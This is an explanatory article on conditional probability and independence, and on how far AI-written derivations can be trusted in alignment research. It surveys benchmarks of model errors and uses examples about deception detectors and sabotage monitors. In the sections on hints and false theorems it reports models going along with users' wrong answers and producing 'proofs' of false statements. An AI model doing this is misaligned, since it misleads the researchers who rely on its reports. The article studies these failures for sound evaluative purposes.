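# Trusting AI-Generated Derivations in Probabilistic Reasoning for Automated Alignment Research

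## Conditional probability, independence and why alignment theory depends on them

In automated alignment research, AI agents do most of the research on how to make AI systems safe and well-intentioned. Some of this work is experimental, where an agent trains a model, changes something and measures the result. The theoretical part consists of derivations, which aim to show step by step that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. Many of these derivations concern probability. A typical conclusion is that the chance of some bad behaviour, given everything an overseer can observe, is below a certain bound. Even well-trained people get such claims wrong, and the wrong version often reads as smoothly as the right one. Anyone who wants to rely on an AI-generated safety argument therefore needs to be able to tell sound probabilistic steps from unsound ones, which requires only a handful of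 definitions.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A among the cases where B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), for P(B) > 0.

Since P(A and B) equals both P(A | B) P(B) and P(B | A) P(A), Bayes' rule follows in one line:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B).

Bayes' rule turns the probability of some evidence given a hypothesis A into the probability of A given the evidence. This requires the base rate P(A), which is how probable A was before anyone looked at the evidence.

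Suppose a detector reads a model's answers and flags the ones that look deceptive. It flags 90% of deceptive answers and 9% of honest ones, and 1% of all answers are deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are honest and it flags 891 of those. So 90 of the 981 flagged answers are deceptive, or about 9%. (That this matches the 9% of honest answers that set off the detector is an accident of the numbers.)

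Someone who concludes that a flagged answer is 90% likely to be deceptive because the detector catches 90% of deceptive answers has confused P(A | B) with P(B | A). Ignoring the base rate is a slightly different mistake. A person can keep the two conditional probabilities apart but still divide the 90% detection rate by the 9% false positive rate and conclude that the odds of deception are ten to one. Ten is the factor by which a flag multiplies the prior odds. If 1% of answers are deceptive, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99. If 10% were deceptive, about 53% of flagged answers would be deceptive.

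A derivation can also confuse an event with its complement (the event not happening), which is harder to notice. When the condition stays the same, P(not A | B) = 1 − P(A | B), so the detector, which flags 90% of deceptive answers, misses the other 10%. But no such rule connects P(A | B) with P(A | not B), so it is wrong to calculate the false-alarm rate on honest answers as 1 − 0.9 = 10%. A derivation that does this gets a final figure of 8.3% instead of the correct 9.2%, and a reader who checks only whether that figure is plausible will miss the error.

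### Independence, and how conditioning can destroy it

Events A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) P(B), so that learning B leaves the probability of A where it was. Two variables X and Y are independent when this holds for every pair of their values. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for all values x and y and every z that can occur. In words: once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probabilities for X. Two thermometers in one room are a familiar case. Their readings rise and fall together, but given the true temperature, what remains is each instrument's own error, and one error carries no news about the other.

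Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Let X and Y be the results of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let Z = X xor Y, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The triple (X, Y, Z) has four equally likely values: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of the variables are independent. For instance, X and Z are both 1 in one case out of four, which is ½ × ½. But given Z = 0, X determines Y completely. This can happen when we condition on a collider, which is a variable caused by two others, as Z is here.

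This example refutes two inferences that look harmless. The first is that independent variables stay independent after conditioning. X and Y are independent, but given Z, each determines the other. The second is that pairwise independence implies joint independence. If the three variables were jointly independent, all three would equal 1 with probability ⅛, but the actual probability is 0.

Either mistake could enter a safety argument. Two monitors that each miss 1% of sabotage attempts will both miss one attempt in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same attempts. Even if careful measurement showed that the misses were independent across all attempts, they might still be dependent among the attempts that a third system let through, because looking only at those attempts means conditioning on that system's decision.

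### Measuring uncertainty and dependence in bits

Exact independence is rare outside textbooks, so theorists need a way to say that two things are *nearly* independent. They take it from information theory, and the starting point is entropy,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

the average uncertainty about X, in bits. A fair coin has one bit. Whether a given answer in the detector example is deceptive has only 0.081 bits, since "honest" is such a safe guess.

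KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The divergence between P and Q is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if an event has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

Mutual information is how much Y tells about X:

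I(X;Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left in X after learning Y. The sum in the middle is just a KL divergence, between the actual joint distribution and the one X and Y would have if they were independent. The conditional version, I(X;Y | Z), computes the same quantity within each value of Z and averages the results. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. For the two coins, I(X;Y) = 0 and I(X;Y | Z) = 1 bit.

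These are averages, and averages can hide rare events. The detector's flag carries about 0.026 bits about whether an answer is deceptive, roughly a third of the 0.081 bits a perfect detector would carry. Whether a small number of bits is small enough depends on the base rate. At this base rate, a theorem that some signal carries less than 0.1 bits about deception would be true even of a signal that exposes every lie.

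### Where alignment theory makes such claims

Claims of this kind are central to at least three bodies of alignment theory. The first is about natural latents, hidden variables that make observables independent of one another and can be recovered from each of them. The second is about debate protocols, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge and theorists try to bound the probability that the judge reaches a wrong answer. The third is the Alignment Research Center's work on estimating what a neural network will do, which is unusual in deliberately assuming independence.

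The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without needing a sample in which it does. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) provides its template for this kind of reasoning. When nobody knows how X and Y are related, the paper estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X] E[Y], and revises the estimate if someone points out a relation. (Strictly, the equation expresses a lack of correlation, which independence implies.) Its worked example is twin primes, pairs of primes x and x + 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If we treat the primality of x and x + 2 as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N, and infinitely many overall. All known corrections together raise the count by about 30%, mainly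 because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. Nobody has yet proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. In early September 2026 the best proved result, by OpenAI's GPT-6, was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). The record had been 246 until a few days before.

The same argument applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues use this case to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The probability in a heuristic argument covers the chance of an unlikely outcome when the assumptions hold, but not the chance that someone overlooked a relation. A confident estimate is therefore no evidence that nobody overlooked one.

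For neural networks, the presumption of independence becomes a first approximation to be corrected. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks with random weights. They estimate a network's average output by carrying a summary of the activations forward from layer to layer, without running inputs through the network. For two activations, the average of the product is the product of the averages plus a covariance term, and higher-order terms refine the approximation further. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, their best algorithms beat random sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also prove error bounds for wide networks, under conditions that include polynomial activation functions.

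Random weights are the favourable case, though, because a trained network is full of structure, and structure breaks a presumption of independence. ARC holds that whenever such an estimate fails there is a reason, and that an estimator could incorporate that reason as advice. This is still a conjecture, and ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Ordinary proof checking can verify a theorem about an estimator, such as an error bound, but not an individual estimate, which depends on nobody having noticed a relevant correlation yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good general estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

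### AI as a theorem prover, and three ways to check its work

AI systems can now produce serious proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. The certification did not depend on anyone following the argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, nobody yet understood the proof's many steps on the day of its release.

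A strong overall record doesn't show that a particular derivation is sound. In October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, regard as normal for frontier mathematics. Around 45% of the release's 722 papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, as Xena (2026) points out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). In the code for one paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the headline result is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader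 who assumed that the Lean code covered the main theorem would have been wrong. These figures are base rates, and someone about to build on one derivation needs evidence about that derivation, which they can get in three main ways.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small core called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends also running the proof through several external checkers, in the hope that they will not share a bug.

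A symbolic checker is a program that decides a restricted class of mathematical claims by exact rules or exact calculation. A very small one could list the four outcomes of the coin example and add up fractions, which would catch both errors about independence.

In adversarial review, people or AI systems check work by trying to find errors in it. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a Google model found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. The preprint's definition required *perfect* consistency, which always holds, but its construction achieved only *statistical* consistency, which has a tiny probability of failing. Human reviewers initially missed the difference. Ordinary prompts tended to produce superficial reviews, so the researchers had the model write a review, challenge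 its own findings as possible hallucinations, and then refine what was left.

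## Seventy probability problems: textbook exercises and disguised paradoxes

Psychologists have documented people's errors in judging probabilities since the 1970s, and language models learn from text that people wrote. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tests whether the models make the same kinds of mistakes, using 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 problems whose obvious answer is wrong. The average score was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the other problems.

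### How the test worked

The 20 hard problems mostly need elementary mathematics. Some come from the psychological literature, Martin Gardner's puzzle books and puzzles that Daniel Litt posted on X, and the researchers wrote others. They reworded the borrowed ones so that models would not recognise them. They published all 20 with solutions in *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026).

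In one problem, a blindfolded man can tell red apples from green ones by touch with 85% accuracy. He draws an apple from a basket of 54 red and 6 green ones and says it is green. The same calculation as for the deception detector gives a probability of 17/44, or about 39%, that he is right.

In another problem, four players roll unusual dice. In the published solution, Carlo's die has two sixes and four zeros, and he loses to each of the other three more often than he wins. But when all four roll together, he wins a third of the matches, more than anyone else. A model that infers the four-way result from the pairwise ones will get this wrong.

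The researchers tested one model family from each of eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4. They ran each with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Each of the 16 configurations attempted every problem four times. The researchers marked the answers to the hard problems by hand. For the textbook exercises, Gemini 3.1 compared each answer with the reference solution, and a person then reviewed the marking.

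Most questions were open-ended, because the correct option in a multiple-choice question can hint at the right method. Marks depended only on the final answer, so a model that reached the right number by a bad argument got full credit. The scores are therefore an imperfect measure of how often the derivations were sound.

On the textbook exercises, nine of the 16 configurations scored above 99%, and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Reasoning helped a lot on the hard problems, and Mistral Large 3 was the only clear exception. The best configuration on the hard problems, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 0.84.

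### The golden sheep

The most instructive hard problem is a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and offers a chance to switch. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3, because the first pick is right with probability 1/3.

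In the Florence version, the doors hide two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep because its billionaire owner would pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant can recognise this "golden sheep" but the host cannot. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both of the other doors do. The sheep behind it is the ordinary one. Should the contestant switch?

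Bayes' rule needs the probability of this observation for each thing that could be behind the first door:

| Behind the first door | Prior probability | Probability that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If the golden sheep is behind the first door, the other doors hide the car and the ordinary sheep, so the host has to show the ordinary one. If the car is behind the first door, the host picks one of the two sheep at random. The products add up to 1/2, so

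P(golden sheep behind first door | host shows ordinary sheep) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

The contestant wants the sheep and should therefore keep the first door. Several models answered "switch", the correct answer to the original problem. Switching would be right for a contestant who wanted the car, which is behind the other closed door with probability 2/3 in both versions.

The likelihoods in the middle column depend on how the host chooses a door. If the host had opened one of the other two doors without knowing what was behind it, and had happened to reveal the ordinary sheep, the likelihood in the first row would be 1/2 instead of 1. The first two products would then be equal, and switching would make no difference. The contestant sees the same sheep in either case, but whether switching helps depends on how likely the host's procedure was to reveal it under each hypothesis.

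A model that matches the problem to a memorised one skips this step and in effect uses the old problem's likelihoods. A safety argument can skip the same step. If an auditor has read a thousand transcripts and found no sabotage, the strength of that evidence depends on how the transcripts were selected.

### Recognising a problem instead of solving it

To measure how much models rely on recognition, the researchers also gave them the classic paradoxes in their familiar wording. The models solved these almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. The researchers use the term *token bias* for a model doing better when the wording resembles its training data than when the same structure appears in different words. Models without step-by-step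 reasoning did worst.

This measurement is rough. Avena and colleagues note that some of the stronger models identified the original problem despite the disguise. This probably makes the drop look smaller than it would with perfect disguises. But a story about a billionaire's sheep is also longer and odder than the classic problem, so some of the drop could come from ordinary misreading.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations better. The study changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models, all with extended reasoning switched off, answered 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions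 correctly. The 100 human participants did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%).

The researchers also tested the models' memory by giving them the first 40% of each riddle and asking for the rest word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the *less* likely it was to solve the twin. This pattern would result from recalling a stored answer, not from misreading.

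Older models had the same weakness with logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the classics but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the original puzzle's solution. More structured prompts only narrowed the gap.

### Wrong hints, and who wrote them

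The Florence researchers then added a misleading hint after each hard problem, in the form of a user's opinion about the right answer. This is a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with what a user believes even when it is false. There were three kinds of hint:

- **A wrong answer alone**, chosen to match the mistake a person would typically make. Scores fell by 11% on average.
- **The same wrong answer with a fallacious justification** that the researchers had written. Scores fell by 7%.
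- **A wrong answer and justification from another model**, taken from the earlier tests. For each problem the researchers used the model with the best average score among those that had got it wrong. Scores fell by 34%.

These are relative losses, so a model that scored 0.60 without a hint would score about 0.40 after a 34% loss. Every configuration lost some accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning, which had helped a lot on the hard problems, gave no clear protection against this loss. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did well without hints but were very vulnerable to model-written hints.

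Oddly, a bad justification did slightly less damage than none. Perhaps a model can identify and reject a fallacy when it is explicit. Model-written justifications would then be worse because their fallacies are harder to see. The researchers similarly suggest that models' wrong arguments have the same form and plausibility as right ones.

But the third condition both added reasoning to the hints and changed their wrong answers to ones that a good model had given, which other models may have been inclined towards anyway. The researchers did not test these wrong answers without the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the 34% comes from persuasive writing and how much from the models' tendency to make the same mistakes.

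Either explanation is a problem for using one model to check another's derivation. The reviewing model starts in the third condition, with access to a fluent argument by another model. If it agrees after reading the argument, that is weaker evidence than if it had reached the same result alone. A sensible precaution is to have the reviewer derive the result from the assumptions alone, then compare the two derivations. This would not remove errors that both models are prone to make, but it would keep the reviewer from picking up errors by reading the other model's argument.

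### Are the models "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners"?

Avena and colleagues draw this broad conclusion from 20 hard problems. Repeating each problem four times reduces the noise from a model's random variation, but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. If we treat the 20 as a random sample of tricky problems, the standard error of the 0.59 average could be as large as 0.11. That error is too small to explain the gap to 0.96, but small differences between individual models on the hard set mean little.

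Some of the problems are also less clear-cut than the scores suggest. In one, a thief takes two plants at random from a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob "saw that one of the two plants was a petunia". The task is to find the probability that both are petunias. If Bob happened to glimpse one of the plants, the probability is 1/2, the official answer. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, it is 1/3. The wording allows either reading, so a model could condition correctly and still be marked wrong.

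The official answer to another problem depends on an unstated simplification. A game show's maximum prize is drawn uniformly between 10 and 25 million. The host then draws a random integer between 0 and that maximum, and puts that amount in one envelope and half of it in another. Alice opens one at random and finds 8 million. What can she expect if she switches?

The other envelope holds 4 million if the host drew 8 million, and 16 million if the host drew 16 million. For a maximum of M, each amount has a probability of about 1/M. A draw of 8 million is possible for every maximum, so averaging over M gives it a weight proportional to ln(25/10) ≈ 0.916. A draw of 16 million requires a maximum of at least 16 million, and its weight is ln(25/16) ≈ 0.446. The expected amount is therefore

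(4 × 0.916 + 16 × 0.446) / (0.916 + 0.446) ≈ 7.93 million.

The published answer is 8.06 million because the solution assumes every amount is a whole number of millions. Under the literal wording, the answer is 7.93 million, which is less than the 8 million Alice already has, so someone who relied on the published figure would switch when they should not.

These two problems cannot account for the main result. Even if every model had scored zero on both, leaving them out would raise the average only from 0.59 to 0.66. They matter more for the best configuration, whose score would rise from 0.84 to 0.93 under the same assumption.

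The average also includes the eight configurations without step-by-step reasoning. Anyone who relies on a model for a serious derivation would turn reasoning on, and would probably set it higher than the medium effort used in the study. The study includes the problems because people tend to get them wrong, but it has no human comparison group. If failing the golden sheep problem shows that a model doesn't genuinely reason, the same presumably applies to the many people who would also fail it.

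The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that, in the spring of 2026, a near-perfect score on textbook probability was a poor predictor of how a model would do when a problem resembled a familiar one but had a different answer.

The companies have since released much stronger models. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 70 problems on them, so any estimate of how they would do has to come from other tests. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of 100 research-level mathematics questions correctly in a single run in September, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85. But the spring models did not lack general mathematical ability. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write full proofs. The same model, at a lower effort setting, scored no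 more than 0.84 on Florence's elementary puzzles.

### Proofs of false statements

More recent evidence shows a related failure, in which models "prove" false statements when users ask them to. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 2025 competition problems to make plausible but false theorems. GPT-5, the best of the eleven models they tested, produced a "proof" in 28.5% of cases, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 70.1%.

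The failures were more common where checking is hardest. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 defended 21% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47% when it could not. When the researchers staged conversations in which the false theorem seemed to be the model's own idea, the strongest models were hardly affected, but the weaker ones did worse, by up to 15.6 percentage points. This is a risk for any research agent that proposes its own lemmas and then tries to prove them. Letting a model choose the best of four of its own answers helped only a little, because it often chose a proof of the false theorem over an honest answer.

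Some of the autumn 2026 models do far better. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Dekoninck and colleagues, describes BrokenArXiv, a test they renew every month with false claims from research mathematics. Since August, each claim has been one that a new paper refutes, such as a disproved conjecture. GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 answers to the August set. It identified the statement as false 77 times and answered 91 times that it could not prove it.

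Only 2 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 106 attempts on the September set ended in a claimed proof. Both were for the same statement and relied on a 1996 theorem that the new paper had shown to be false. The mistake came from the published literature, and a careful human might well have made it too.

An honest refusal is only useful if the model still claims proofs when they exist. The researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the corresponding true statements, and it claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 attempts. A claimed proof was 35 times as common for a true statement as for a false one. By Bayes' rule, if half of the statements put to the model are true, a claimed proof makes a statement about 97% likely to be true. If only one in ten is true, as could happen with an agent that generates conjectures freely, the figure is about 80%. The factor of 35 is very uncertain because it rests on only two claimed proofs of false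 statements. Both percentages are the probability that the statement is true. Its proof could still be wrong, and the researchers did not check the 70 proofs.

Newer models are not automatically reliable in this way either. BrokenArXiv gives partial credit for admitting failure, so a system that always abstained would score 66.7%. On the October set, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored only 39.8%. None of the open-weight models scored above 66.7%.

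BrokenArXiv also presents a false claim without any argument for it. The Florence models lost the most accuracy when they saw a wrong answer together with another model's reasoning, which is what an AI reviewer of a flawed derivation would see. A good score on BrokenArXiv is therefore not enough to show that a model can be trusted as a reviewer.

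## Tests of independence reasoning and of consistency between a model's probabilities

A wrong answer to a disguised puzzle shows that a model made a mistake, but not at which step. Narrower tests help locate the mistake. Some check whether a model can identify when one fact changes the probability of another, and others check whether the probabilities it gives in separate answers are consistent with each other.

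In many of these tests, the model gives only a number, without a derivation. Misjudging how many people live in a district is an estimation error, which is different from an invalid step in a proof. A derivation can be valid even if its assumptions are unrealistic, so researchers can find that a model's estimates are badly inconsistent and still learn little about its proofs.

### Two causes of one effect

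Suppose a training run crashes if a disk fails or the memory runs out, and never otherwise. Each fault has a probability of 0.1, independently of the other. The run crashes with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and since a disk failure always causes a crash,

P(disk failed | crash) = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53.

Now someone checks the memory. If it ran out, that explains the crash, and the probability of a disk failure falls back to 0.1. If the memory was fine, the disk must have failed, and the probability rises to 1. The crash is a collider, so the two faults are independent only until we learn that the run crashed. Psychologists call the drop from 0.53 to 0.1 *explaining away*.

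Experimenters use two scores, for causes C₁ and C₂ and an effect E:

explaining away = P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

Markov violation = | P(C₁ | C₂) − P(C₁ | not C₂) |

In the example, explaining away is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The Markov violation is 0, because the state of the memory is not evidence about the disk when nobody knows whether the run crashed.

People do poorly on tests of explaining away and of independence between causes. In a 2017 experiment, 48 New York University students read short stories about economics, sociology or the weather, each with two causes and one effect, and judged probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. When they knew the effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present made them only slightly less confident in the other. They also tended to think one cause more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect.

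Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four models the same tasks as the students. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro wrongly treated one cause as evidence for the other. They also violated independence more than the students did.

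Later models did much better. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) tested 30 models and settings, including several from the GPT-5 family. Of these, 27 explained away, and 24 did so more than the students, who scored 0.09. OpenAI's o3 showed no Markov violations. Eight of the 30 showed violations when they had to answer immediately, and step-by-step reasoning helped most of them but made a few worse.

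Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, then replaced the variables' names with random strings and added irrelevant sentences. Most models still respected independence better than people do. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many of them, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely reacted to any of the changes. (The students never saw the harder versions, so for those the human figure is only a rough yardstick.)

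The students' weak explaining away may not be a mistake, because the stories gave no probabilities. Suppose the training run still crashes half the time for some unmentioned reason when neither fault is present. If the run has crashed and the memory was fine, the probability of a disk failure is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18, and the correct explaining-away score is 0.08, close to what the students scored. Dettki and colleagues found that people allow more for unmentioned causes than most models do. Earlier theoretical work suggests that unmentioned causes are only part of the explanation and that people often explain away too little.

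The Markov violations are harder to excuse, because background knowledge probably didn't cause them. A student could reasonably think that big cities tend to be less religious, but the original experimenters reversed the direction of the variables for some participants, and this made no significant difference.

No one seems to have run these tests on the models of autumn 2026. Given o3's results, those models could probably handle problems with three variables, but a derivation about a real system would involve more variables, with many paths between them.

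### Reading independence off a graph

The general rule for such cases is *d-separation*. Draw each variable as a point, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. A variable is a collider on a path if the arrows on both sides of it point into it, so the same variable can be a collider on one path but not on another. Given a set of known variables, a path is blocked if

- it passes through a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or
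- it passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it directly or indirectly causes is known.

Two variables are independent given the known ones if every path between them is blocked.

The benchmark Corr2Cause runs this rule backwards. A model gets a list of correlations and independences among up to six variables and has to decide whether a causal claim follows. Several graphs usually fit the same list, and the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them. The task also assumes that every independence comes from blocked paths. (The two coins and their xor break this assumption: Z depends on both coins and yet is independent of each.)

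Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, show how a derivation of this kind can fail. Their example has five variables, A to E, and the question is whether A and C must have a common effect. They must, and the argument takes four steps:

1. Pairs that no listed independence separates must have a direct link. These are A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.
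2. A and B are independent when nothing else is known, yet both have links to C. So C must be a collider between them, A → C ← B. By the same reasoning, A → E ← B.
3. B and D are independent given A and C. Knowing C therefore has to block the path from B through C to D, which means that C is not a collider on it, and the arrow runs C → D.
4. Since A → C → D, an arrow from D to A would close a loop. So A → D, and D is a common effect of A and C.

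Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning and answered "no". It had correctly worked out that A and B both cause E. To test whether A and D could be directly linked, it then considered the path B → E ← A – D and wrote, "Conditioning on A opens this path (A is a collider)."

But the collider on this path is E. One of the arrows at A points away from A, so knowing A blocks the path, and E also blocks it because E is not known. The model treated the path as open and concluded that a link between A and D would make B and D dependent given A and C. That would contradict the premise, so the model removed the link and thereby lost the common effect.

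Conditioning on a collider does open a path, and an argument by contradiction can validly rule out a link. The model's only mistake was misidentifying one variable's role. This is a failure of derivation in the strict sense, and a reader who checked only that each rule was valid would miss it.

### What writing the graph down changed

Sun and colleagues tried a two-turn remedy that uses no outside solver. In the first turn, the model fills in a fixed form with the links, the separated pairs, the colliders and the arrows it can determine. In the second, it gets the completed form back and uses it to answer the question. On the example above, the same model now found A → D ← C and answered "yes".

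Only 180 of the 1,162 test claims are true, so always answering "no" would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of true claims that a model accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. With the form, Qwen3.5-27B's average F1 score over three runs rose from 77.5 to 86.5, and the model accepted 86% of the true claims instead of 72%. The gain in F1 ranged from 4 to almost 13 points across runs.

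An extra turn alone did not improve the model's score. When the model wrote its first-turn analysis as ordinary prose, it scored 67.6, compared with 73.0 in a single turn, and accepted 71 false claims instead of 27.

The comparison has one flaw, which is that the single-turn baseline's instructions left out a condition in the rule for identifying colliders, while the form's instructions included it. The omission probably explains little of the gain, since the related model Qwen3.6-27B did no better than its baseline when it got the form's instructions without having to fill in the form.

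Most of the remaining errors came from building the graph. In one full run, the graphs for 81% of the items passed a validity check, and 98.4% of those graphs implied the right answer. The model also relied heavily on whatever graph it had. When the researchers hid the premise and supplied a valid graph that implied the opposite answer, the model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases, so a mistaken graph would presumably mislead it just as easily.

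GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest proprietary model in the Corr2Cause comparison, had less room to improve and went from 85.4 to 88.6. The researchers tested the newer GPT-5.6 only on other tasks, with mixed results. On puzzles about spatial positions, it did better when it wrote a graph than when it wrote prose, and best when it answered directly. On puzzles about family relationships, it did far better when it wrote prose.

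The graph also makes a derivation easier to check, because it turns 47,000 characters into a dozen short claims, each of which a person or a program can test.

### The law of total probability

Consistency tests rest mainly on the *law of total probability*. If a set of cases covers every possibility without overlap, then

P(X) = Σ P(case) × P(X | case).

An example comes from Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. In a hospital survey, 18% of workers are in surgical wards, and 13% of those suffer from anxiety. Among the other 82%, the figure is 10%. For a worker about whom we know nothing else, the probability of anxiety is

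0.18 × 0.13 + 0.82 × 0.10 ≈ 0.105.

Any safety argument that adds up the probabilities of the ways a system could fail uses this law, and the total will be wrong if the cases overlap or leave something out.

### When the question supplies every number

If the question contains all the numbers, applying the law is a short derivation. Small models from 2024 and early 2025 did poorly even at this. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, 2025) gave six models a table showing how often each combination of several variables' values had occurred. To find the joint distribution, a model only has to divide each count by the total. To find a conditional distribution, it has to select the rows that meet the condition, add the counts of rows that differ only in variables the question doesn't ask about, and divide by the total for the selected rows.

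The researchers measured error by total variation distance, the largest gap between any event's true and stated probabilities. With 54 possible combinations, no model's error on the joint distribution exceeded 0.02. On conditional distributions, the error was 0.198 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.084 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.016 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Pournemat and colleagues say that models did better on joint distributions in all their tasks, but their results include exceptions. When asked to name the most frequent outcome, Llama 3.1-8B was right 62% of the time on conditional distributions and only 21% on joint ones, probably because the conditional distributions had far fewer outcomes to choose from. The prompts discouraged the models from writing code. In a separate experiment where GPT-4.1-mini had to count raw observations itself, access to a code interpreter removed most of the difficulty.

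Newer models make few such errors. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Potash asked for P(X), the probability of each case and P(X | case) in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. He then compared the direct answer for P(X) with the sum of P(case) × P(X | case) over all cases. On synthetic problems with every number given, the two differed by less than 1.5 percentage points on average for every model, but there were only 15 such problems.

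One of them still produced a revealing slip. It concerned 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged slowly and some fast. How likely is a battery to keep its capacity if someone charges it slowly, whichever line it came from? DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging mostly on the older line, where it worked much better. The right calculation weights each line by its share of *all* the batteries:

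0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 ≈ 0.605.

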